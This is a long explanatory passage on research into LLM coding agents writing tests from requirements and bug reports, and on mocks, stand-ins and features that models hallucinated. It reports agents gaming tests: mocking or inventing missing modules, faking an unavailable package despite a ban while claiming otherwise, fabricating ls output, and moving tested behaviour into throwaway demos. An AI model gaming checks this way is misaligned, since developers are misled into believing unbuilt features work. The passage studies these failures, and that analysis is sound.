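In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, Binhang Qi and colleagues present Req2Test-Bench, which measures how well agents test behaviour whose code they cannot see. They collected 5,086 requirements from eight open-source projects, including several online-shop systems, written in five programming languages. Each requirement is a short scenario in ordinary language that gives a starting situation, an action and an expected outcome. The project's developers had already written a working test for every scenario.

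The agent received the scenario, a copy of the project with code removed, and the declarations of the "target interfaces". These are the public methods that the developers' test calls directly to perform the action and check the outcome. Because the agent had these names and signatures, the benchmark does not measure how well agents guess the names of unwritten code. Agents still had to find helper functions and ways of setting up data, and they sometimes invented names for these. For example, GPT-6 Luna called a nonexistent `Tools::link_rewrite()` in 40 of its tests for the shop system PrestaShop.

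Qi and colleagues hid the code at two levels. In the "target-hidden" version, they replaced the code that carries out the required behaviour with placeholders that only raise an error, and left the rest of the project readable. In the "all-hidden" version, they replaced all the production code (the product's own code, not its tests) in the same way. Both versions kept shared test data and set-up code but left out the code behind the developers' existing scenarios. The agent could run commands in either version, but none could show it the hidden behaviour.

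The researchers then ran each finished test against the complete project and, if it passed, against the mutants. They counted a test as behaviourally adequate only if it passed and killed every mutant that the developers' own test killed, an average of about 121 mutants per requirement. They tried eight combinations of agent, model and reasoning effort on 2,051 of the requirements, taking one from each group with near-identical tests.

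| Agent and model | Passed (target hidden) | Adequate (target hidden) | Passed (all hidden) | Adequate (all hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.8% | 33.8% | 75.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9% | 35.9% | 78.4% | 34.8% |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.5% | 34.4% | 73.7% | 30.7% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-6 Sol | 73.5% | 31.3% | 65.3% | 29.1% |
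| Codex CLI, GPT-6 Luna | 66.2% | 28.3% | 57.1% | 27.8% |
| Codex CLI, DeepSeek, reasoning off | 57.6% | 23.6% | 47.4% | 21.3% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek, reasoning off | 32.7% | 18.1% | 26.5% | 16.6% |
| Aider, DeepSeek, reasoning off | 9.7% | 4.5% | 9.7% | 4.4% |

Codex CLI with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest pass rate, at 82.8%, but was adequate for only 33.8% of the requirements. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest adequacy, at 35.9%. OpenHands and Aider scored low mostly because of runs that ended without any test. GPT-6 Sol cost 30 times as much per test as GPT-6 Luna but was adequate only 3 percentage points more often.

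This standard is demanding, because a test that misses one mutant in a hundred doesn't meet it. The passing tests from the combination with the 82.8% pass rate killed, on average, 91% of the mutants that the developers' tests killed. But when Qi and colleagues accepted any test that killed at least 95% of those mutants, the success rate rose only to 53.9%, 29 points below the pass rate. They also found that 77.9% of this combination's inadequate tests ran a faulty line that the developers' test had caught, and passed anyway. The original refund test also runs the line that reduces the balance and passes even when that line is faulty.

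Hiding the rest of the code made little difference to adequacy. Among the five combinations with high reasoning effort, it reduced the pass rate by 2.5 to 9.1 points and the adequacy rate by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Surrounding code seems to help an agent write a test that runs, for instance by showing which inputs a function rejects, more than it helps the agent decide what to check.

To specify behaviour before the code existed, agents depended on the requirement, which often left things out. Qi and colleagues examined 200 inadequate tests from five combinations and attributed between 90% and 99% of each combination's cases to unstated information. In over half the cases, the scenario named a starting situation that a test could create in several ways. One requirement for python-docx, a library for Word documents, concerned a style that the developers' test loaded from a sample file. GPT-6 Sol's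 test created the style directly in code and killed only 10 of the 110 mutants that the developers' test killed.

In up to 28% of cases, the scenario stated only part of the expected outcome. In 25 scenarios from a toolkit for the Algorand blockchain, the text mentions only a few fields of a response, but the developers' tests compare the whole response. Only 9 of the 320 passing tests for these scenarios were adequate. A human newcomer to the project might well have made the same omission.

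For 120 of the 200 tests, this information was in files available to the agent. A paragraph in the prompt telling agents to set up situations with the project's own test data and helpers raised adequacy by 6 to 15 points on 231 requirements. When one of the researchers reworded some requirements to state what the developers set up or checked, without mentioning any code, GPT-6 Luna's adequate tests also rose, from 2 to 14 on 17 of the Algorand scenarios and from 25 to 36 on 60 python-docx requirements. That researcher had already seen the developers' tests, so the experiment shows how much the missing information helps but not how often an ordinary author would think to include it.

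Qi and colleagues accept that an inadequate test may be a fair reading of the written requirement. Their score measures how closely an agent agrees with people who knew the project. That is a sensible comparison for tests written before the code, because a programmer or agent building only what the tests check will leave out whatever the developers knew but never wrote down.

### Tests written from bug reports

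Bug reports give an agent something more definite to work from, because the faulty code already exists and the agent can run it. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,963 GitHub issues from 51 projects in eight languages, each with the developers' fix. The agent received the issue and the unfixed project, and wrote tests without seeing the fix.

An attempt counted as a success only if at least one of the agent's tests failed before the fix and passed after it, and none failed after the fix. A test that passes before the fix has not detected the problem, and one that still fails afterwards is checking for something else or for the wrong result.

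Kusama and colleagues ran the agents on a 340-issue subset. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding on 65.3% of the issues, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 56.5%. Opus 5 succeeded on 82.5% of the Python issues but only 52.5% of the C++ ones. All twelve combinations of agent and model did better on Python than they did overall, so results from Python alone overstate how well agents do this.

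Opus 5 wrote a failing test for 89.1% of the issues, but it wrote one that passed after the developers' fix for only 79.4%. In about 14% of the issues, it wrote such a test but at least one other test in the set failed after the fix. That left 65.3% with no failures after the fix.

Some of the mistakes were small. A user of ripgrep, a text-search program, reported that a combination of options printed too many lines. The agent's test expected the right lines, but with a line number in front of each, and it didn't turn on the option that prints line numbers. The test failed before the fix and would still have failed after any correct fix.

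One issue in Express, a JavaScript web framework, was a request for errors in `async` functions (functions that may finish their work later) to reach the framework's error handler automatically. The agent wrote a correct test, then rewrote it to satisfy the project's style checker. The new version used an ordinary function that returned a "rejected promise", another way for JavaScript code to report a delayed error. The developers' fix covers only functions declared as `async`, so the new test failed against it. Express users would arguably also want the behaviour the new test described, but the developers' fix is the benchmark's standard.

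This rule is less useful for code that nobody has written. The refund test fails beforehand simply because it imports a function that doesn't exist, and it can't pass until somebody writes that function. If that person writes the function to satisfy the test, a pass is weak evidence that the test was right. In Multi-SWT-Bench, by contrast, the fix came from developers who had never seen the agent's test.

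### Before the code or after it

An agent that writes its tests first at least cannot copy mistakes from the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis measured how much this matters in *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026). They had five models attempt small Python problems from three benchmarks, ten times each. They kept only solutions that ran but gave wrong answers, discarded those that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, and chose the hardest remaining fault for each problem. The same model then wrote tests. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty solution and passed on a correct one.

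Models detected about 25% of the faults when they saw only the problem description, and about 14% when they wrote tests in the same conversation as the faulty code. All five models showed this gap, which ranged from 7.9 points for Llama 3.3 to 17.7 points for GPT-4.1 mini. Models given both the description and the faulty code did only 1.9 points better than models given the code alone, so they seem to have mostly followed the code. Asking the models to reason step by step did not close the gap.

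The tests written from descriptions caught more faults than other tests, even though they were not generally more numerous, did not consistently cover more lines, and often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the expected results explain the difference. If the refund function wrongly allowed a refund of 5000 cents from a balance of 4000, a model that had read the code might test this case and expect "pending", so the test would run the faulty code and pass.

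Models catch bugs more often with the tests they write after reading correct code than after reading buggy code. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), 8.51% of generated tests caught the bug when models had read the fixed version, against 2.98% when they had read the buggy one. A model can learn the right expected results from correct code, but not when the software has yet to be written.

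Two other studies found little or no benefit from having agents write tests as they work. For *TDD inside the agent loop* (2026), Birgitta Böckeler had Claude Sonnet 4.6 build a small, a medium and a larger piece of business software from scratch. Each of five batches included two solutions made with TDD and two made without it. One batch also included two solutions for which Sonnet wrote tests first but did not work one test at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the solutions without being told how Sonnet had made them.

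A solution written without TDD ranked first in four of the five batches. Three of the batches used the medium task and shared the same two non-TDD solutions, so their results are not independent. Neither approach had clearly better mutation scores. On the small task, the TDD solutions scored 93.6% and 93.2%, against 89.6% and 92.3% without TDD. In the first medium batch, they scored 81.0% and 77.3%, against 84.2% and 89.6%. TDD used between three and eight and a half times as many tokens, although many of these were earlier text reread at low cost.

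When Böckeler had Opus look for reasons in the session records, it found that the runs without TDD had designed the whole program before writing any of it. The TDD runs tended to keep whatever structure the first test required, and left out behaviour the agent had not thought to test. One TDD run added a number of employees to a dollar total and wrote a test requiring it. Böckeler warns that the sample is very small and that a model did nearly all the judging, but has stopped telling agents to write tests first until better evidence appears.

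In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, whose hidden tests OpenAI later found to reject many correct solutions. They took existing runs by six models, then ran four of the models again, telling two to write at least one new test file per task and the other two not to write any.

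| Model | New instruction | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Input tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in tasks solved was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 went from writing test files for 2.4% of the tasks to writing them for nearly all. It solved 27 tasks it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved, which probably reflects ordinary variation between runs as much as any effect of the tests. The two models told not to write tests each solved slightly fewer tasks, and Chen and colleagues do not rule out a real loss. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the plausible range runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2.

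Many of these test files would make poor specifications. Files that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote while solving a task contained about 20 statements that print a value and only 5 that check one. The agent mostly used the files to see what the program did. Agents also typically wrote the first test file about 40% of the way through a run, so the tests were often not written in advance.

### Why the results need not conflict

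These studies measure different things. Konstantinou and colleagues counted the faults that tests caught, using only faulty code. Böckeler used a model to rank finished programs and their tests, and Chen and colleagues counted solved tasks. An agent that writes correct code at the first attempt gains nothing from a good test, at least until someone changes the code.

A real improvement in an agent's tests could barely change the number of tasks it solves. GPT-5.2 failed about 28% of the tasks in the study by Chen and colleagues. If its tests had caught 25% of those failures instead of 14%, and it had repaired every fault they caught, its solve rate would have risen by about 3 percentage points (0.28 × 0.11 = 0.031), or about 15 more tasks in every 500. The plausible range for GPT-5.2's actual change was −2.8 to +2.8 points, so a study of this size would have trouble detecting such an effect,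 and Böckeler's handful of runs could not detect it. The percentages come from different kinds of tasks, so the 3-point figure is only a guide to scale.

The studies also differ in how independent the tests were of the code. In the study by Konstantinou and colleagues, the model wrote the better tests in a fresh session, without seeing any code. In Böckeler's TDD runs, the agent wrote tests and code in the same session. An agent that can see the whole request can settle on an implementation before it writes the first test, and Böckeler suspects that this removes much of the reason for writing tests first. If the agent misunderstands the request, its tests and code will probably share the misunderstanding, whichever it writes first.

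Other results also depend on the set-up. In *TDD-Agent*, removing the instruction to write tests first lowered three models' scores by only 0.6 to 1.7 points. In *TDAD* (2026), general instructions to follow TDD raised the rate at which a small model broke working behaviour from 6.08% to 9.94%. A short prompt listing which existing tests to check worked better. Neither study contradicts the finding that reading faulty code makes a model's tests worse.

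### When the expected result is wrong

The studies so far mostly concern tests that require too little. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) provides unusually direct evidence of how a wrong requirement affects code. In its system, SecGent, a model reads a programming task and writes one test for ordinary behaviour and one for security. SecGent freezes both tests before any code exists. The same model, in a separate role, then writes the code without seeing the tests. If the code fails either test, the model receives the error messages and may try up to two repairs. SecGent keeps a repair only if it passes a test that the code previously failed and still passes everything it passed before.

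Five models each wrote five programs for each of 119 tasks. SecGent kept 291 repairs to these programs, and Al Mamun and Uddin checked them with the benchmark's own tests, which SecGent had not used. After repair, 71 programs that had failed the behaviour or security tests passed both, and 11 that had passed both failed at least one. The other 209 repairs did not change whether the program passed both, even though all of them had improved results on SecGent's tests.

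One of the 11 had to list the contents of a folder by running the standard command `ls -l`. The first version did this correctly. A generated test also required the folder's own name to appear in the output, but `ls -l` lists only what is inside a folder. The model changed the program to check for the name and, if it was missing, add a made-up line in the format `ls` uses. The program then passed both generated tests but gave users false information.

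Of the other 11 harmful repairs, ten came from the four open-weight models. Wrong expectations about ordinary behaviour caused three of these ten, and security tests that rewarded unsafe code caused five. One of these security tests expected ten bytes of content from a five-byte block of memory. The remaining two came from tests that were correct but incomplete. The task was to store values in the header of a web response, and the repaired programs rejected every value with a space in it, including valid ones such as `gzip, deflate`. The test did not detect this because its only ordinary value was `en-US`. The eleventh repair came from Claude Sonnet 5.5, which responded to a build error in the test environment by removing a database component that the program needed.

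On balance the repairs still helped, raising the share of programs that passed both of the benchmark's checks from 72.3% to 77.1% for Gemma 4 and from 89.4% to 92.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 66 of the 71 improvements, the first version had failed the benchmark's tests of ordinary behaviour. A test written in advance can therefore be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, as long as it is right more often than the code.

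Weaker models may not meet that condition. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) had models correct their own answers to basic programming problems. The models improved substantially over successive rounds when given the benchmark's correct tests, but their own tests were much less reliable guides. Agents can also misjudge the outcome of a test. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), where agents built web applications, TDD did not consistently help when Qwen3.5 had to both write the application and interpret the failures. It misjudged test results, made needless repairs, and used up its allowed rounds of feedback before reaching the real defects.

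The model wrote a first version of SecGent's programs without seeing the tests, and the folder program was correct until a test led to a wrong change. A developer who builds a missing function from an agent's test has no earlier version to compare it with. If the shop's bank pays refunds at once but the test expects "pending", the developer will write a function that returns "pending" and passes the test. Customers will then wait for refunds they have already received.

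## How stand-ins hide that something is missing

Until someone builds `billing.refunds`, the refund test fails at its import line. An agent that has to get every test passing can give the test something else to call instead of building the module. The substitute is usually a mock, the kind of stand-in that the Pact team used before its provider existed.

### A refund test that checks only a mock

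Suppose the agent rewrites the refund test like this:

```python
from unittest.mock import Mock

def test_partial_refund_starts_as_pending():
    refunds = Mock()
    refunds.issue_partial_refund.return_value = {"status": "pending"}
    result = refunds.issue_partial_refund("ORD-1042", 1500)
    assert result["status"] == "pending"
```

This version of the test no longer imports the function from the shop's own code. Python's *unittest.mock* explains that a mock creates methods and attributes when code first accesses them, so the line after `Mock()` creates `issue_partial_refund` and sets its return value. The test then calls the method and compares the result with "pending". Both values come from the test, so it would pass in an empty folder, or with any other string in both places. The original test killed one of the three mutants of the finished refund function, but this version kills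 none because it never runs the function.

Most developers would notice the problem in a test this short, but it is harder to see when real code sits between the test and the mock. Suppose the shop has a working function, `cancel_item`, that calls the refund service to return the customer's money and then shows "Refund on its way". A test can pass `cancel_item` a mock refund service and check the message. This is a reasonable test of `cancel_item`, but it passes whether or not the refund service exists. If the service doesn't exist, a customer who cancels an item in the live shop gets an error.

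Mocks can also catch faults that other checks miss. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment function that should try again if the bank's service times out. The mock bank times out on the first call and approves the payment on the second. A faulty version carries on after the approval and calls the bank a third time. The correct and faulty versions both report a successful payment, so a check on the result passes. Only a check that the function called the bank exactly twice finds the fault, and it would be awkward to arrange a timeout at a real bank.

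### Mocks checked against the real interface

Python can compare a mock with the object it replaces. The `patch` tool swaps a named object for a mock while a test runs, so it first has to find the object. With `autospec=True`, it also copies the object's methods and the inputs they accept into the mock. The table shows what happens when a test mocks `issue_partial_refund` in four ways and calls the mock directly.

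| How the test makes the mock | No `refunds` module | Module exists, function doesn't | Function exists, but the test leaves out the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Mock()` | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| `patch` | Error | Error | Passes |
| `patch` with `create=True` | Error | Passes | Passes |
| `patch` with `autospec=True` | Error | Error | Error |

With the option `create=True`, `patch` adds a missing function for the length of the test and removes it afterwards. The option is meant for functions that a program creates while running. It is off by default because, according to the documentation, with it on "you can write passing tests against APIs that don't actually exist".

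The option doesn't help when the whole module is missing, but a test can work around that too. Python keeps a list of loaded modules, called `sys.modules`, and checks it before searching the disk. If the test puts a mock in that list under the name `billing.refunds`, even the original import line succeeds.

The errors in the table also look different from the one in the original refund test. When `patch` decorates a test function, it looks up its target only when the test runs, so pytest collects the file normally and reports a failed test, with exit code 1 instead of 2, although the cause is still a missing module.

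Autospec checks names and the number of inputs, but not behaviour. Once the shop has a real `issue_partial_refund`, an autospecced mock of it accepts the order number and amount in the wrong order, accepts dollars instead of cents, and returns "pending" even if the real function returns "completed". If a class has an attribute that starts out as `None`, Python's empty value, autospec replaces it with an ordinary mock, which accepts anything. Autospec also can't detect attributes that an object acquires only when the program creates it, so it rejects some real attributes.

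A plain mock can also hide breakage caused by a later change. If a developer renames the refund function and forgets to update `cancel_item`, a test that uses a plain mock still passes even though the shop is broken. Autospec would catch the old name. Python's documentation recommends integration tests, which run real components together, to catch faults in how the parts connect. Pact's check against the real provider serves a similar purpose when different teams build the parts.

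### How often agents add mocks

Kent Beck has complained that language models sometimes choose a mock, seemingly at random, where the real object would have been fine. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) looked for this pattern in over 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025. The commits came from 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects that contained instruction files for Claude, Copilot or Cursor. They identified 48,563 agent commits by checking whether each commit named an agent as author or co-author.

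Agents changed test files in 11,035 of these commits and added mocks in 3,934 of those, or 36%. Among non-agent commits that changed tests, 26% added mocks. Part of the gap exists because some projects use mocks much more than others. In the 179 projects with at least 50 agent commits and 10 test commits, the median share was 36% for agents and 28% for everyone else, which the researchers class as a small effect. In 282 projects with fewer agent commits, the medians were 27% and 24%, and the effect was negligible.

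These figures show that agents add mocks somewhat more often, but not that they add too many. Hora and Robbes detected mocks by searching for names that contain words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". A hand check of 100 commits confirmed 94. The search doesn't distinguish between mocks that replace a slow external service, a simple object that the test could have used directly, or a function that doesn't exist. It also misses stand-ins with ordinary names. The comparison group may also include agents' work, because a developer who commits an agent's code without crediting the agent counts as a human author.

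Some agents probably added mocks because they were instructed to. Home Assistant, a home-automation project, tells agents to mock external services, and its main repository had 61 agent commits that added mocks, among the most in the study. The browser-use project tells agents never to mock anything except the language model. It had only five commits that added mocks, two of which seemed to break the rule. Most projects give agents no guidance on mocks. A GitHub search in October 2025 found about 112,000 instruction files for Claude, of which 13,000 mentioned mocks.

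Ning and colleagues came closer to the case of a missing artifact by removing the real dependencies' code from the agents' workspace. They took tests for 165 pieces of Java and Python code and deleted the mocks, the mocks' prepared answers, and the checks on how the code called the mocks. They then asked models and agents to write the deleted parts again. Three agents, all running DeepSeek-v4-pro, sometimes ran out of time, but nearly all the tests they delivered passed.

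Many of the mocks' prepared answers still differed from the reference versions. Depending on the agent, 63 to 77% matched in Java and 53 to 55% in Python. A different answer isn't always wrong, since two values may serve a test equally well. But an agent that can't see the real component has to guess how it responds, and running a test against that guess won't show whether it is right. Giving the agents more time slightly raised the share of passing tests but didn't make the mocks more faithful.

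### Classes that models add to make a test run

Models sometimes write the missing code themselves. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis had three models write tests for 393 classes in six Java projects, using four existing tools and a simple prompt (*How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, January 2026). When a test failed to compile or run, the model saw the error and could retry up to five times. In several cases, a model left the test unchanged and added a new class, or a Java interface (a list of methods that a class promises to provide), to override part of the existing program.

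Between 3.9% and 6.2% of the generated files contained extra classes or interfaces, depending on the tool. About 10 to 30% of the added classes were empty. One, written by DeepSeek, contained only the comment "Simple test class". The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3, which are well behind current ones, and the code under test already existed. The study therefore shows that models respond to errors in this way, but not how often today's agents do it when a feature is missing.

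Adding a class can be legitimate. Konstantinou and colleagues found that some code can't be tested properly without helper classes, although the models' attempts at them mostly failed. If a test imports `billing.refunds`, somebody has to create that module eventually. The agent has implemented the feature if the shop can use the new code to issue real refunds, even if the agent wrote it only to get rid of an import error. A class called `FakeBank` in the test folder is also legitimate, because developers can see from its name and location that it's a fake. So is an empty function during TDD, as long as somebody fills it in later.

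Suppose the agent defines a class called `RefundService` inside the test file and has it return "pending". The test passes, but no other part of the shop uses the class. In Java, the test can run this stand-in even when a real `RefundService` exists, because a class defined inside the test takes precedence over one of the same name elsewhere. The agent may have defined the class only to fix a compiler error about a missing name, without intending to deceive anyone. A developer who reads only the test report will still believe that refunds work.

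Intent is harder to rule out when an agent is told not to do this. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, gave agents small projects to set up, each needing a package they had no legitimate way to get, for example because it was on a company's private server. The tests could pass only if the agent faked the package or changed the tests. Agents usually wrote a fake, and the two existing set-up tools in the study mostly recorded these runs as successes.

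A rule against such replacements reduced them but didn't reliably stop them. One agent twice reminded itself of the rule, then created the package anyway and wrote, "This is the expected environment setup, not a test workaround." Matter cautions that the logs show what agents wrote before acting, not necessarily why they acted. The experiments were also small. In a simple agent that Matter built, faking stopped when a clear ban came with a way to report that the task was impossible, and an accepted report ended the run without a passing test. In one of the two existing tools, most runs still faked the package despite the ban and the reporting option. Faking stopped in that tool only after Matter also replaced a prompt that stressed passing the tests and removed a repeated reminder to pass them.

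An agent can also satisfy the tests with a separate program. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that had the tests while they worked put the tested behaviour in a throwaway demo. They either left the requested library unused or didn't write it.

### Documented modules that nobody built

Documentation can name missing code without any stand-in, because nobody runs a README file (a project's introductory page), so nothing fails. In *The Testability Gap* (November 2026), Chen, Xu and colleagues surveyed 59 projects that combine language models with modules named after ideas from cognitive science, such as "theory of mind". They chose the most popular Python projects on GitHub that described themselves as cognitive architectures, and looked up every Python file that each project's main documentation mentioned.

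Thirteen projects mentioned no files, and in 21 every file mentioned existed. The other 25 mentioned at least one file that was missing. Chen and colleagues searched the full visible history of these 25 projects for the 186 missing files. They found that 27 had existed and been deleted. The other 159, or 85.5%, did not appear in any commit. Some of the documentation told users to run scripts that the project did not contain.

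One project accounts for 66 of the 159 missing files that had never existed. Without it, the figure is 93 of the remaining 120 missing files (77.5%), so the finding doesn't depend on that project. A few of the paths were never meant as real files, such as the example name `your_code.py`. Developers may also have written files that they never uploaded, which wouldn't appear in the visible history. The shortest history in the sample was a single commit, so it couldn't show whether a file had been deleted earlier.

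Chen and colleagues did not examine who wrote the documentation, so their census is not evidence that agents invented any of the 159 files. They also checked five older cognitive architectures, such as Soar and ACT-R, and found no missing files. This difference does not establish that language models are responsible, because with only five older projects it was not statistically significant (p = 0.059), and people also describe modules they plan but never write. Researchers could find the commit that introduced each missing path and check whether it names an agent, as Hora and Robbes did for mocks, but this would miss text that a developer had copied from a chatbot.

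### What a pass proves

A passing test is evidence about the code that ran, which may not be the code named in the test's title.

| What the test ran | What a pass proves | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Only a plain mock | The mock returned the answer that the test gave it | The whole feature |
| Real code that calls a plain mock | The real code handles that answer as the test expects | The function behind the mock |
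| Real code that calls an autospecced mock | As above, and a function with that name accepts those inputs | Everything the function should do, since it may be empty |
| A class that the model added to the test file | The added class does what the test checks | Any code that the product can use |
| A project with a fake package | The tested parts of the project run with the fake | The real package |

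The table has no row for a path in a README because no test ran. For the other stand-ins, a developer can often find what is missing by removing the stand-in and rerunning the test. If the refund test then fails with `No module named 'billing.refunds'`, the shop still has no refund module.

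## Developers who build what the models assumed

Once the stand-ins are gone and the refund test is failing again, someone at the shop may decide to write the refund module. Several developers have decided to add features to their own products after language models wrote as if those features already existed. In the best-known cases, which did not start with a test, ChatGPT made a false claim about a music website, models wrote calls to a function that a database didn't have, and agents typed commands that a task tracker didn't recognise.

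### Soundslice's tablature importer

Soundslice is a website for playing, editing and practising sheet music. Its scanner turns photographs of music into notation that the site can play, and Adrian Holovaty, one of its developers, checks the error logs for images that give poor results. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (2025), Holovaty recounts that screenshots of ChatGPT conversations began to appear in the logs. They contained ASCII tablature, or ASCII tab, which is guitar music written in plain typed characters, with a line of text for each string and numbers for the frets.

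The scanner couldn't read these, and for weeks Holovaty didn't know why people were uploading them. He found out when he tried ChatGPT, which wrote out a tab with instructions to create a Soundslice account and import the tab there to hear it. Soundslice had no such feature and, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*, had never advertised one.

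The company considered posting notices telling users to ignore ChatGPT, but decided to write an importer instead, although Holovaty had ranked it near the bottom of the software he expected to write that year. Willison wrote in a post that writing the importer was easier than convincing OpenAI to patch ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's claim was close to the truth. Holovaty, posting on Hacker News as adrianh, wrote that Soundslice had supported tablature for more than ten years, with an editor and importers for several formats. Only the plain-text kind was new. Users had uploaded pictures to the scanner, but Soundslice's help page describes the plain-text importer as a separate option for notation files. The company changed the scanner's on-screen text to tell people about it.

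### Instant's create function

Instant is a database service for web and mobile apps. Originally, developers used `tx.update` both to add records and to change existing ones. Many other databases have separate functions for the two, and models kept writing `tx.create` to add records.

The InstantDB team first tried to correct models that used a `create` method that didn't exist. Its rules file, a set of instructions that developers can give to a model, contains the line "do not hallucinate other APIs" and lists `create` among common mistakes, with the note "doesn't exist, use `update`". The file can only help if the model has it in its context. The team eventually added `create`, according to Nikita Prokopov, who has contributed to Instant and wrote about the change in *Gaslight-driven development* after the Soundslice story.

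The models' guess had some support within Instant itself, which used the term "create" in its permission settings before it had a function by that name. The same rules file describes separate permissions for creating and updating, so a developer could already let users change records without letting them add any.

Instant's *Writing data*, a later page of documentation, introduces `create` as the way to add data. But `update` still adds a record if that record doesn't exist, and an example further down the page uses `update` to create 3,000 records.

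Instant did not build every feature that models might try. According to its instructions for agents on skills.sh, its search filters do not include `$exists`, `$nin` or `$regex`. All three are filters in MongoDB, a popular database, so a model that tries them in Instant is probably using MongoDB's syntax.

### Beads and its hundred commands

Beads is a task tracker that Steve Yegge, a programmer and blogger, made for coding agents. Agents type commands to record their tasks, how the tasks depend on one another, and which ones they have finished. In an interview with Software Engineering Daily (2026), Yegge said that Claude helped design Beads. One result was a "discovered from" link, which records what an agent was working on when it noticed a new task.

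Yegge then watched agents use Beads and added the commands they tried. "What I did was make their hallucinations real, over and over," Yegge wrote (quoted in Willison, 2026). After four months Beads had more than 100 subcommands, along with aliases (other names for the same command) and alternative ways of writing them. Yegge says that agents now need much less prompting to use Beads and that nearly all their guesses are correct. Yegge gives no error rates, and stronger models also came out during those months, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the added commands.

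Such decisions can be small and casual. In *When AI Starts Hallucinating* (2026), from 31 Days of Vibe Coding, a developer recounts changing the login details of an administrator account on a development server because the AI kept assuming different ones and correcting it every time was more work. The developer also admits to assuming that some endpoints were already built and calling them, only to find that they didn't exist.

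### Why building can be sensible

Soundslice couldn't edit ChatGPT's answers. It could have posted notices that the feature didn't exist, but an importer gave visitors what they came for. The team at Instant also had good reason to care how models used its functions. Most users had come to use the product through agents, as Instant mentioned when it announced that the team was joining OpenAI and that its cloud service would close in August 2027. For those users, a function that models kept getting wrong was a fault in the product, even if the documentation was clear.

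A common wrong guess can also reveal a weakness in an interface. Prokopov points out that developers who misuse a function tend to blame themselves, read the documentation and fix their code, so the function's designers may never hear of the problem. A model lets the designers see the "newbie's POV" whenever they like. Prokopov adds that models were trained on millions of other interfaces, so they tend to suggest what most developers would think of first.

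Michael Williams suggests leaving a tool's documentation out of the agent's context and recording which commands the agent tries. Designers usually include the documentation, which steers the agent towards the commands they already chose. Without it, the agent might type `status`, because it has seen `git status` so often, or `upgrade`, because another well-known tool has that command. Williams compares these attempts to the paths that people wear across a lawn, which a landscape architect can fence off or pave.

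The number of wrong guesses can mislead, though. If Instant had counted 7,000 failed calls to `tx.create` in a month, all in code by the same model, that would be evidence of one model's habit, not of what 7,000 developers expected. Trying several models or watching a few people who had never used Instant would be a better test. The number of Soundslice uploads has a similar weakness, since it partly reflected how often ChatGPT recommended the site. But people went to some trouble to upload tabs, so they presumably wanted to hear them.

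A tool may need to refuse even a frequent guess. Justin Poehnelt, writing about command-line tools for agents, recommends treating the agent as an untrusted caller. Agents sometimes put extra instructions inside a file's identifier, for example `fileId?fields=name`, so Poehnelt's tool rejects any identifier that contains a question mark. This is compatible with Yegge's approach, because a tool can accept a second name for a harmless command and still reject malformed input.

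### What the developers give up

An alias takes minutes to add but may have to work for years. *Work Management Commands*, part of the documentation for Yegge's related tool Gas Town, which runs many agents at once, lists `read` as an alias for `show`. A separate command, `gt cat`, also displays a task. The documentation does not link either one to agents' guesses. If the designers later want `read` to mean "mark this task as read", they will have to break every script that uses it in the old sense. Variants also multiply, so a command made of a noun, a verb and an option, each with two accepted spellings, can be written in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, and any change to the command has to work for all eight.

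Yegge accepts that this kind of growth has to stop somewhere. In the interview he recommended "pruning aggressively" and retiring features that aren't worth keeping. He described having to ask a model how parts of his own software worked. He also said he could no longer break Beads, because people depended on it. That conflicts with pruning, since an alias is hard to remove once agents rely on it.

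Building what a model assumed also changes a developer's priorities. Soundslice spent time on its importer that it could have spent on features it had ranked higher. Holovaty was glad to add something useful, but felt that "our hand was forced in a weird way", and asked, "Should we really be developing features in response to misinformation?" One answer is that the company was responding to its visitors, who really did want to hear their tabs, even though a false claim had brought them to the site. This doesn't fully remove the worry, because other groups of users may have wanted other features just as much without a chatbot sending them to the site.

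The pressure on unusual designs may matter more in the long run. One function that updates a record, or creates it if it doesn't exist, is a reasonable design. A program that records each user's latest login, for example, doesn't have to check whether the user already has a profile. Instant kept this behaviour, but its documentation now introduces the conventional `create` first. Prokopov concedes that following models' guesses doesn't work for something "new and unique", because the models won't understand it. He then asks how many developers are making something new, and whether an interface is the right place to be clever. The obvious name is probably best for adding a record to a database. But models will also guess conventional names for a product meant to work differently, and its designer has to be willing to reject those names.

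Some assumptions are unsafe to satisfy. If a model keeps guessing the same administrator password, other people can get that password by asking the same model. Changing the real password to match the guess may do little harm on a private development server, but it would be a serious mistake on a public website.

### Going along with an assumption

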